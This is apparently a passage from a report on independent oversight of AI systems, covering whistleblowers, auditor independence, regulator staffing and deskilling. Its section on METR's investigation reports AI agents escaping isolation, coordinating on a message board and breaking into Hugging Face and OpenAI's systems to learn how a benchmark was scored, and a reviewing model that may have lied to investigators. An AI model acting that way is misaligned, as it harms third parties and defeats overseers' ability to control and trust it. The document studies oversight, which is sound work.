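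In the EU, the bank's employee is better protected. The Whistleblower Directive requires companies with 50 or more workers to have a reporting channel, and if they punish someone who used it, they have to prove they had another reason. The directive has long covered breaches of data protection law, and since August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the AI Act. But the Act's duties on high-risk systems start only in December 2027, so an employee who reports today that the bank's loan reviewers are untrained would not yet be reporting a breach of the Act.

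Anthropic's stock market listing gave its staff one more protection. American law forbids listed companies from retaliating against employees who report what they reasonably believe is shareholder fraud. If a company told investors that a safety check was working, an employee who knew that nobody was carrying it out and reported this might well be protected.

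## Who audits AI systems from outside, and who pays them?

An outside auditor has no promotion at stake when reporting a flaw, but may lose the next contract. How much this matters depends on who chose the auditor. The company may hire one itself, as the bank might hire a consultancy to test its loan software. A public body may send its own staff or appoint an expert. Journalists, academics and campaign groups also investigate companies without an invitation.

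| | Hired by the company | Appointed by a public body | Uninvited |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who pays** | The company | Usually taxpayers, sometimes a levy | Universities, donors or readers |
| **Data** | What the contract or the law provides | What the law lets the body demand | Public records, and whatever they can collect |
| **Model** | Sometimes inspect it directly | Sometimes can demand it | Can use it as customers, if it is on sale |
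| **Staff** | Can usually question them | Can sometimes compel answers | Can talk to anyone willing |
| **Publication** | Often need the company's consent | Usually publish, minus trade secrets | Free to publish, at the risk of a lawsuit |

Uninvited investigators can learn a lot about a system if the right records are public. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained COMPAS risk scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked whether police arrested them again within two years. Among those with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, but only 23% of white defendants. Northpointe, its developer, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Both claims could be roughly right because the groups' overall rearrest rates differed, so the dispute was about which measure of fairness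 should count. The reporters didn't need the formula, but they did need arrest records, and nobody outside a bank can get the equivalent records for its loan applicants.

### Self-assessment and notified bodies in the EU

Under the EU AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems will check their own systems. A company that sells CV-ranking software will compare its documentation and quality management with the Act's requirements, sign a declaration of conformity and put the CE mark on the product. No outsider has to look at the software before it goes on sale, although national authorities can inspect it later.

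Some providers must have their AI systems checked by a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has approved to assess whether products meet EU law before sale. AI in a medical device that already requires outside certification will go through the same procedure, with the AI Act's requirements added. Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, also need an outside check unless they have fully applied harmonised standards. If those standards are still unavailable when the duties begin in December 2027, more biometric companies will need an outside check than lawmakers probably expected.

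A notified body has better access than most auditors. It can examine the training and test data, run its own tests and, as a last resort, demand the trained model. But the provider usually chooses and pays the notified body, and the Act does not require the body to publish its full assessment.

This arrangement has failed before. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone. Its notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never examined the business records. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. The EU Court of Justice held in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices themselves, but had to act on signs of trouble. EU law on medical devices now requires unannounced visits.

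Even a strict notified body would see only the provider's side of human oversight. It can check that the software has a stop button and that the manual explains it, but the people who will use the button work for customers who may not have bought the system yet.

### Yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to have an outside audit every year. The audit covers their duties under the Act, including how they assess and reduce the risks from the software that recommends and removes posts.

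The platform chooses and pays the auditor here too, but with more restrictions. The auditor may not sell the platform related services in the 12 months before or after the audit, and its fee may not depend on the result. The platform must give the auditor access to its data and premises and answer questions. It must also publish the report, without confidential passages. If the opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to set out how it will respond.

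An audit firm may audit the same platform for ten years in a row. If each audit earned the firm €1 million in profit, a harsh first report could put €9 million of later profit at risk. The Digital Services Act also leaves room for leniency, because it asks for "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risk and the auditor judges what counts as enough. Unlike the AI Act's self-assessment, though, these audits at least give the public a document to criticise.

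### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 covers hiring and promotion software. An employer may not use an automated employment decision tool unless it has ensured that the tool has had a bias audit and has given the required notices, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The auditor must be independent, the audit must be less than a year old, and the employer must post a summary online. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

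The audit consists mostly of calculating an impact ratio for each sex and racial group, by dividing selection rates as in the 80% test described earlier. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software, at least until someone sued under discrimination law.

Researchers have struggled to find the audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, 155 students checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted the notice for applicants. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for hundreds of hours and had found 44 reports by November 2024, covering 116 audits by 11 auditors. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States. More than 98% of those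 companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report.

These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because it doesn't cover all applicant-tracking software. As Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out, employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs is covered. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor in the decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrides a conclusion that people reached on other grounds. An employer who says that recruiters give the interview equal weight needs no audit. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders can't tell whether a company is ignoring the law or isn't covered by it.

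The published audits also have problems. Auditors may use invented "test data" if an employer has too little real data, and Gerchick and colleagues found some who had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores will usually look fair, whatever the software does. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so a company can rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. For software that scores people, the law has auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer who interviews only the top 5% could have a large disparity among those applicants that the audit doesn't measure.

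Missing data is the most common weakness. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, but another 60 applicants did not state their sex. If all 60 were women and the tool rejected them all, the rate for women would be 45 out of 160, or 28%, and the ratio would drop to 0.56. Gerchick and colleagues made similar, deliberately extreme assumptions about the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. When they assumed instead that applicants with missing data resembled the others, the share fell to 28%.

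One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when demographic data was missing for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool on anything. The auditor may be lenient, but employers with bad results might also have stopped using the tool or decided that the law didn't cover it. The published audits don't show which of these explanations is right.

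The city was supposed to notice such problems. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on the city's enforcement over the law's first two years. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. If all of these were real, the department caught at most about 6% of them.

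The department relied on complaints, so the Comptroller's staff also tested whether complaints reached it. They called the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never got to the department. According to DLA Piper, the department also had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025.

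### METR's six days at OpenAI

Evaluators of frontier models, the most capable AI models, usually need the developer's permission to see anything ordinary users can't. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on a cybersecurity benchmark when many of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI agreed to an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days.

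METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (26 August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on a message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the benchmark was scored. The report is unusually open about the investigators' access.

| | What METR had | What it lacked |
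|---|---|---|
| **Records** | About 1,300 agent transcripts with raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files | Direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure |
| **Models** | GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran about 5% of the agents | The internal model that ran about 95% |
| **Staff** | Conversations with nine researchers | Any power to compel answers |
| **Scope** | Seven agreed questions, mostly about the agents' behaviour | OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies |
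| **Publication** | The scope and terms of the work, and its findings | Any non-public details that OpenAI redacted |

METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. Using another company's model would have avoided part of this conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have had to let that model process the transcripts. METR says such an investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI help.

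Access improved as the work went on. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted the gaps in its draft, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. They picked 100 messages at random, tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it, and estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant message board activity. Other auditors could use the same check to find out whether a company has left something out, although in this case OpenAI also supplied the messages.

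OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. The report opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions. Such a statement should be standard, because otherwise readers can't tell whether a company has removed the worst findings.

METR refused a fee but was still not fully independent, because companies can decide whether to invite investigators back. It worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and it acknowledged that this affected its judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes a METR employee, Rif Saurous, who told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain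 good relationships" with AI labs.

In a September letter to OpenAI, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026), citing The New York Times, complained that the company had dictated the terms and allowed data on only one week. That is nearly right, because although the agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI supplied more data on request, but the scope left out the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the message boards they had used during training since May. According to the letter, other researchers then found nearly 20,000 posts, which suggests that the operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged.

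OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that OpenAI also engaged the security company CrowdStrike, which helped to validate key findings along with other advisers. METR did not see the report before publication or check its claims. So the only outsiders known to have checked OpenAI's account of its safeguards were advisers that OpenAI had chosen.

Common Dreams quotes two critics, Arnold and Llerena, who want a federal body, modelled on the NTSB, that can compel documents and testimony after serious AI incidents. The NTSB's Tempe investigation supports their case because investigators could draw on records from outside Uber. But that investigation took 20 months, while METR published six weeks after the attack ended. METR's researchers were brought in quickly, and a new agency would still need a way to bring in outside experts while the company's staff are working out what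 happened.

### Laws on frontier audits

No American law yet in effect requires a frontier developer to hire an outside auditor. Illinois will be the first state to require this. Under a law signed in July 2026, large frontier developers must have an independent third party audit their compliance every year from 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains. For the smallest company covered, the penalty for a first violation would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

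Two California laws signed in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, create a register of AI auditors and a voluntary higher tier of state-approved "independent verification organisations". According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, nobody may sell an audit of compliance with the state's AI laws from 2029 without registering. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the audit's subject at the audited company within the past 12 months.

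These rules let companies choose and pay their own auditors, and no company has to have an audit. But if someone sues over harm from a model, whether the developer had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Developers therefore have a reason to buy audits, and to prefer auditors who won't write anything that could be used against them in court.

In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would have licensed organisations judge whether a very large developer's safety framework is adequate, and would separately have an auditor certify that the company follows it, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*. The separation is useful because a company could pass a compliance audit every year by following a very weak framework. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the bill would also have GAO report annually on whether the auditors remain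 independent of the AI industry. OpenAI supports the mandatory outside assessment but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill went to House committees in July.

On 18 November, a panel of four experts appointed by California's governor recommended compulsory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters reports that the panel also suggested the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors, so that AI companies no longer hire them. None of this is law yet, as Wiblin points out in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, and the legislature returns on 7 December.

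The EU can already appoint an auditor that the developer did not choose. Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code.

### An experiment on auditor pay

The best evidence on whether it matters who pays auditors comes from an experiment on factory pollution, not on AI. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The law there required highly polluting plants to have their emissions audited every year. Auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and water, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

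The researchers studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly assigned about half of them to a new system for two years.

| | Old system (240 plants) | New system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| **Who chose the auditor** | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| **Who paid** | The plant | A central pool |
| **Fee per plant** | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees |
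| **Rechecks** | None that auditors knew about | 20% of readings |
| **Reward for accuracy** | None | In the second year |

For the rechecks, engineers from independent colleges arrived unannounced, usually within two weeks of the auditor's visit, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per plant and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Late that year, the researchers also secretly rechecked a sample of plants under the old system.

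Under the old system, auditors often reported false readings. For particulates, a kind of air pollution, they reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but rechecks found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while rechecks found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings falsely showed compliance. The average fee was below the estimated cost of taking the samples, so many auditors had probably not taken them all.

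The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution under the new one, so honest auditors moving into the new system can't explain the whole result. Pollution itself fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had reason to worry, since the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the study.

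The rechecks did not have to be frequent. If an auditor fakes one reading at each of ten plants, and each reading has a 20% chance of being rechecked, the chance that none of the fakes is rechecked is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%.

The experiment can't show which part of the new system caused the effects, because every plant in the treatment group got all the parts. Testing each combination of random assignment, central pay, rechecks and accuracy bonuses would have meant dividing the plants into 16 groups of about 30, probably too few to detect anything but very large differences. The bonuses began a year later than the rest, and Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that they helped, but that comparison was not randomised.

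The parts also probably depend on one another. An auditor who earns more but faces no rechecks can still take a bribe. If rechecks are the only change, the plant can still hire an auditor known for leniency. And if auditors are assigned at random but paid less than the work costs, they may skip the measurements. A government that copied only the cheapest part might therefore get little of the benefit.

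Supporters of private auditing often argue that concern for their reputation will keep auditors honest. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. But the threat of collapse did not stop Andersen from approving those accounts, and auditors in Gujarat probably won business by being known for leniency.

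### What may not carry over to AI

AI auditors rarely have an equivalent of a second engineer measuring the same chimney with the same instrument. Two competent, honest evaluators could disagree about whether a model is dangerous because they chose different tests. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A bonus for agreeing with the recheck might therefore reward auditors for using the most conventional test.

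The bias may also lie in what an audit leaves out. Gujarat's auditors reported false numbers, which a recheck is good at exposing. In New York and at OpenAI, the main concerns were omissions, such as applicants of unknown race or the weeks outside the agreed period. A recheck that used the same data and scope would confirm the report without revealing these omissions.

Gujarat also had hundreds of fairly similar plants and more than 30 audit firms. Only a few companies develop frontier models, and few organisations can evaluate them, so assigning evaluators at random might not change much. Because the models are secret, a company could also reasonably object to a randomly chosen auditor with poor security.

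Hiring software is a closer match because it has many users, the calculations are standard, and a second auditor can repeat them on the same data. If New York rechecked 20% of the 44 reports that Gerchick and colleagues found, it would examine only about nine. But publishing accurate ratios would matter less than in Gujarat unless the city also set and enforced a limit.

### Pools, rotation, public auditors and researchers

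An auditor pool would apply Gujarat's method directly. Companies would pay a levy into a fund, and a public body would assign the auditors and pay them a fixed fee. Gujarat adopted random assignment and rechecks in January 2015, according to 3ie, an organisation that funded the study. The fee is easy to get wrong, and a regulator should be suspicious of any audit priced below the cost of the work it describes. In Gujarat, the new system cost 21,000 rupees (about $420 at the time) more per plant than the old average, not counting rechecks.

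For frontier models, the public body would probably have to choose the auditor by expertise instead of by lottery. The company still couldn't pick someone friendly, but the soft pressure METR described would remain unless the company also lost the power to decide what the auditor sees. A pool also gives whoever runs it a good deal of power, and if the AI industry captured that office, it could influence every audit.

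Rotation requires a company to change its auditor after a set number of years. A new auditor has no old mistakes to hide and may notice things the previous one had stopped questioning. But rotation did little about the incentive to be lenient in Gujarat, because a plant could choose another lenient firm. The old system there barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and 29% of readings still falsely showed compliance.

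Rotation also loses expertise, which probably matters more for AI than for chimneys. On their third visit, METR's investigators were still correcting a basic misunderstanding about whether a recurring name on the message board referred to an agent or to a phase of a project. If auditors need a year to understand a developer's systems, they spend about a third of a three-year term just learning them. A better compromise might be a single non-renewable term of five or six years, with the regulator choosing the auditor. This would give the auditor time to learn the systems and remove the incentive to protect a contract.

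Public auditors have no clients to please. New York's Comptroller did not depend on employers or software vendors, and found problems that the city had missed. But public auditors also answer to someone, as the dismissal of the American inspectors general showed, and a government that wants its AI industry to grow may not welcome a critical report. They also need legal powers, because a public laboratory that can test models only with developers' agreement has much the same reason as METR to stay on good terms with them.

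Audits by uninvited researchers cost the least, but companies can block the researchers' access. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising using data from volunteers. Facebook cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, but an FTC official replied that the settlement did not require Facebook to disable the accounts.

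The EU's Digital Services Act protects outside research better. Researchers can ask large platforms for publicly available data, and since October 2025, those approved by a national regulator can also get internal data to study risks to society. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

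The AI Act has no equivalent right of access. A more modest protection would prohibit companies from banning or suing researchers who test their products in good faith and report security flaws responsibly. A university could then send a thousand invented CVs through a hiring tool to see whether names affect the scores, but this protection would not have given anyone access to OpenAI's transcripts.

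## Do the watchdogs have enough skilled people?

Legal access to a company's transcripts and source code doesn't help an auditor much if they can't interpret them. Overseers in different jobs also need quite different skills.

| Job | Subject knowledge | Knowledge of the software | Other skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker reviewing Joan's claim | Benefit rules, and how families share money | Which flags are often wrong | Getting the facts from a claimant |
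| Auditor of the agency | Enough benefit law to recognise a wrong refusal | How to test it on past cases | Statistics and sampling |
| Regulator | The law in each field it supervises | Enough to know which records to demand | Investigating, and building a case that survives in court |

It helps Joan's caseworker to know that the shared-account rule is often wrong about relatives, but the caseworker doesn't need to know how developers trained the model. An auditor can be very good at statistics and still need a welfare lawyer to identify which refusals were wrong.

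A regulator needs staff with a mix of skills. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists ten kinds of technical specialist, including experts in model security and people who have audited AI systems. Lawyers need at least two years' relevant experience, including hands-on work such as compliance checks or investigations. The office also wants operations staff to track its dealings with companies and notice missed deadlines. It doesn't ask for experience of welfare or medicine, which is reasonable because it mainly supervises general-purpose models. A national authority that inspects Joan's fraud score will need that experience.

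### Europe's new AI regulators

Counts of the AI Office's staff differ. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*. An October 2026 AFP story in The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, gives about 125.

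Fewer people enforce the Act. The two units responsible together had 71 staff when their new powers took effect in August, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. One handles regulation and compliance, and the other, the AI safety unit, examines how the most advanced models manage risks such as cyberattacks. The safety unit had 36 people according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and over 40 according to Virkkunen.

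The Commission expects to hire about 40 more people for the two units in 2027 if the budget allows. If it fills every post and nobody leaves, they will have about 111 people, some of whom will work on parts of the Act that don't concern general-purpose models. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising those models alone, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

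By October the AI Office had sent companies more than 30 requests for information. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told AFP that the office's staffing was nowhere near enough for the risks. But the EU also waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after American export control orders, a problem that more engineers in Brussels would not have solved.

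National authorities will supervise most other AI systems, but many governments have missed the August 2025 deadline to name their authorities. In November 2026, six of the 27 member states still had no authority and ten more had made only provisional decisions, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek article that draws on Politico. That leaves 11 that had finished. In June, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that keeps a country-by-country list, had counted nine.

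The two counts disagree about Hungary. The article includes it among the six, but according to the institute's list, a 2025 decree gave the job to the minister for enterprise development. If the list is right, Hungary's problem is instead one of independence. A minister whose job is to help businesses grow is an odd choice for a role that the AI Act requires to be carried out "independently, impartially and without bias" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 70 AI Act Designation of national competent authorities and single points*).

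Some countries are dividing the work among many bodies. Ireland has named 15, and a Latvian government report suggested 12 to 14. This makes good use of existing expertise, since a medicines agency, for example, already understands medical devices. But Latvia has fewer than two million people and may struggle to find a dozen machine-learning experts willing to work as inspectors.

Germany has published unusually detailed staffing plans. Its Federal Network Agency, which also regulates energy, telecoms, post and railways, took up its AI Act powers on 29 July 2026 (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). According to the parliamentary budget report by Schäfer, Hoppermann and colleagues (2026), *Bericht des Haushaltsausschusses*, the agency needs 35.2 specialist posts and 9.8 support posts for this work. These figures are for posts needed rather than people hired, and the report leaves the details of funding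 to later budget talks.

At the start of 2026 the agency had about 34 full-time equivalents supervising the Digital Services Act and the AI Act together, out of a staff of 3,033, according to the Bundesregierung's *Zu den Aufsichts- und Kontrollmandaten der Bundesnetzagentur im Bereich der Digitalpolitik* (2026). The government could not yet say what qualifications the AI Act staff would have. If a thorough inspection takes four people three months, all 35 specialists could complete about 35 inspections a year, with nobody left to answer complaints.

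### Staff without powers, and powers without staff

Britain's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff, more than the AI Office's two enforcement units combined. It has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, began with much less money. Congress provided up to $10 million for it in 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. Britain had announced £100 million for its institute's forerunner in 2023.

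The US road safety regulator has the opposite problem to Britain's institute. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order recalls and demand records, but its specialist office for vehicle automation was tiny even before the government cut jobs in February 2025. Press reports at the time said the office lost about three of its seven people. Reuters reported that the agency as a whole lost more than a quarter of its staff that year.

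| Body | Staff or budget | Access to companies' systems |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 71 people in two enforcement units (2026) | Can demand it |
| Germany's Federal Network Agency | 45 posts needed for the AI Act (2026) | Can demand it |
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff | By agreement with developers |
| US AI testing institute | Up to $10 million (2024) | By agreement with developers |
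| US road safety regulator's automation office | About four people (early 2025) | Can demand records |

Pay is one obstacle to hiring. In 2025 the AI Security Institute advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, or roughly $190,000. Anthropic advertised interpretability research jobs in the United States at $315,000 to $560,000, excluding shares. The institute's top salary was therefore about 60% of the bottom of Anthropic's range, although the gap would be smaller if both jobs were in London. The German budget allows about €110,000 per specialist post for staff costs, which include more than salary.

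Still, the British institute has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so some experts will take a pay cut for work they consider important. For most oversight jobs, agencies don't have to compete with AI developers. An agency that wants to check its fraud score needs a good statistician and an experienced caseworker, and AI developers are unlikely to be recruiting caseworkers.

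### Boeing and the borrowed inspectors

A regulator that can't hire enough experts can use those who work for the companies it regulates. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this on a large scale, authorising employees of aircraft manufacturers to check designs and approve documents on its behalf while the manufacturers continue to pay them.

Boeing's 737 MAX had an automated flight-control function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS used only one sensor at a time. False readings set it off repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

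Boeing relied on pilots to oversee MCAS. Its safety analysis assumed that they would recognise a malfunction and start to correct it within about four seconds. But the company also asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the pilots had some causal power but very poor epistemic access.

Several official inquiries examined how this design passed certification. The US transportation department's inspector general found that the FAA initially delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016. An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. The FAA's office for Boeing had about 45 people, while the delegation programme had roughly 1,500 Boeing employees.

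In September 2020, the U.S. House transportation committee published the harshest report. It described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS malfunction and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA, although some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew. The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the representatives who replied said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% said they feared consequences if they reported it.

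Skilled staff are not much use if their managers can ignore them. The committee found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own specialists in Boeing's favour on another safety question, the protection of the rudder cables.

In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual employees who represent it and to give them an FAA adviser. The law also limits the FAA's ability to delegate approval of new safety-critical features until it has reviewed how the manufacturer intends to show that they are safe. Manufacturers' employees who report problems are protected too. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors and to activate only once per event, and pilots had to train for it in a simulator.

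These reforms reduced the conflict of interest but did not remove it. In February 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing's new reporting structure made retaliation harder, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff decisions. In 2019 the FAA took back the final safety sign-off for each new MAX. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume some of those sign-offs, in alternate weeks.

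There is a good case for keeping delegation. Acting FAA head Daniel Elwell told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the work internally would take roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary supported continued delegation in January 2020. Company engineers know the aircraft better than anyone else, and an independent inspector who barely understands a design may approve whatever the company says about it.

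The usual compromise is to delegate routine parts and have the regulator examine new or dangerous ones. MCAS shows why that is difficult. Its first version could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees at high speed and looked like a minor feature. Boeing later let it move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees at low speed, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change. A regulator needs its own experts and up-to-date information from the company to decide what is routine, and the FAA was short of both.

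Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, recommend a similar division for advanced AI, based on nine auditing systems, mostly American. Public bodies would take part directly in safety-critical tests that require inside access to a model. Under public supervision, private auditors could audit company governance and security, and run tests that need only ordinary access. Large jurisdictions such as the EU or the US might need hundreds of public auditing staff, by the paper's own rough estimate.

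The study by Stein and colleagues compares how the nine systems divide the work but does not measure how well each one performs. For example, it describes American public bodies as heavily involved in every step of certifying aircraft, but that system approved the Boeing 737 MAX.

### Losing the skill to oversee

Skilled people can lose their skills after a watchdog hires them. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, argues that people stay competent through practice, which automation takes away. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI may stop noticing when an important clause is missing. New staff may never acquire the skill at all. A caseworker who joins Joan's agency after the software arrives sees only claims that score 80 or more, and so never learns what an ordinary claim looks like.

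The best-known evidence comes from a study in Poland, *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It covered 19 experienced doctors at four centres who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used it. The study compared the three months before the software arrived with the three months after.

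| | Examinations | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall. It remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex.

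But the study was observational, and AI wasn't the only thing that changed. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI, pointed out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The heavier workload alone may have led doctors to find fewer growths. The last row of the table also shows that, even with the software, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had without it a few months earlier. That gap is small enough to be chance, but the later patients could also have had fewer growths, or working conditions could have got worse.

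Three months also seems a short time for such a large loss of skill. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they still did almost half of the later ones without AI. A better test would give the software to a randomly chosen group of doctors, keep all the doctors' workloads similar, and then have everyone work without it. Until someone runs such a trial, the Polish result justifies monitoring how well doctors perform without AI, but it doesn't reliably show how much using AI reduces that performance.

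Aviation offers evidence about which skills fade. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising instrument failures. The sample was small, but the finding is relevant to caseworkers and auditors, whose work is much more like those mental tasks than like steering.

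The World Economic Forum article proposes regular practice without the system, as pilots do when they fly without the autopilot. This is sensible but may not be enough. If AI caused the decline in the Polish study, it did so even though the doctors worked without it almost half the time. They may also have needed feedback, since a doctor who misses a growth without AI usually doesn't find out.

Joan's agency could combine the two. In one file out of ten, the caseworker would record a decision before seeing the software's score and reason, and then compare them. The agency should also include some ordinary low-scoring claims, as DWP does with its control cases. Someone would have to establish the right answer in a sample of the files, because otherwise caseworkers would only learn to agree with the software.

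### Training, sharing and paying for experts

Neither attending a training course nor holding a formal qualification shows that someone can do the job. Germany requires technical supervisors to have a degree or certificate, which is good evidence that they understand vehicles, but not that they will spot a bad manoeuvre on a screen at night.

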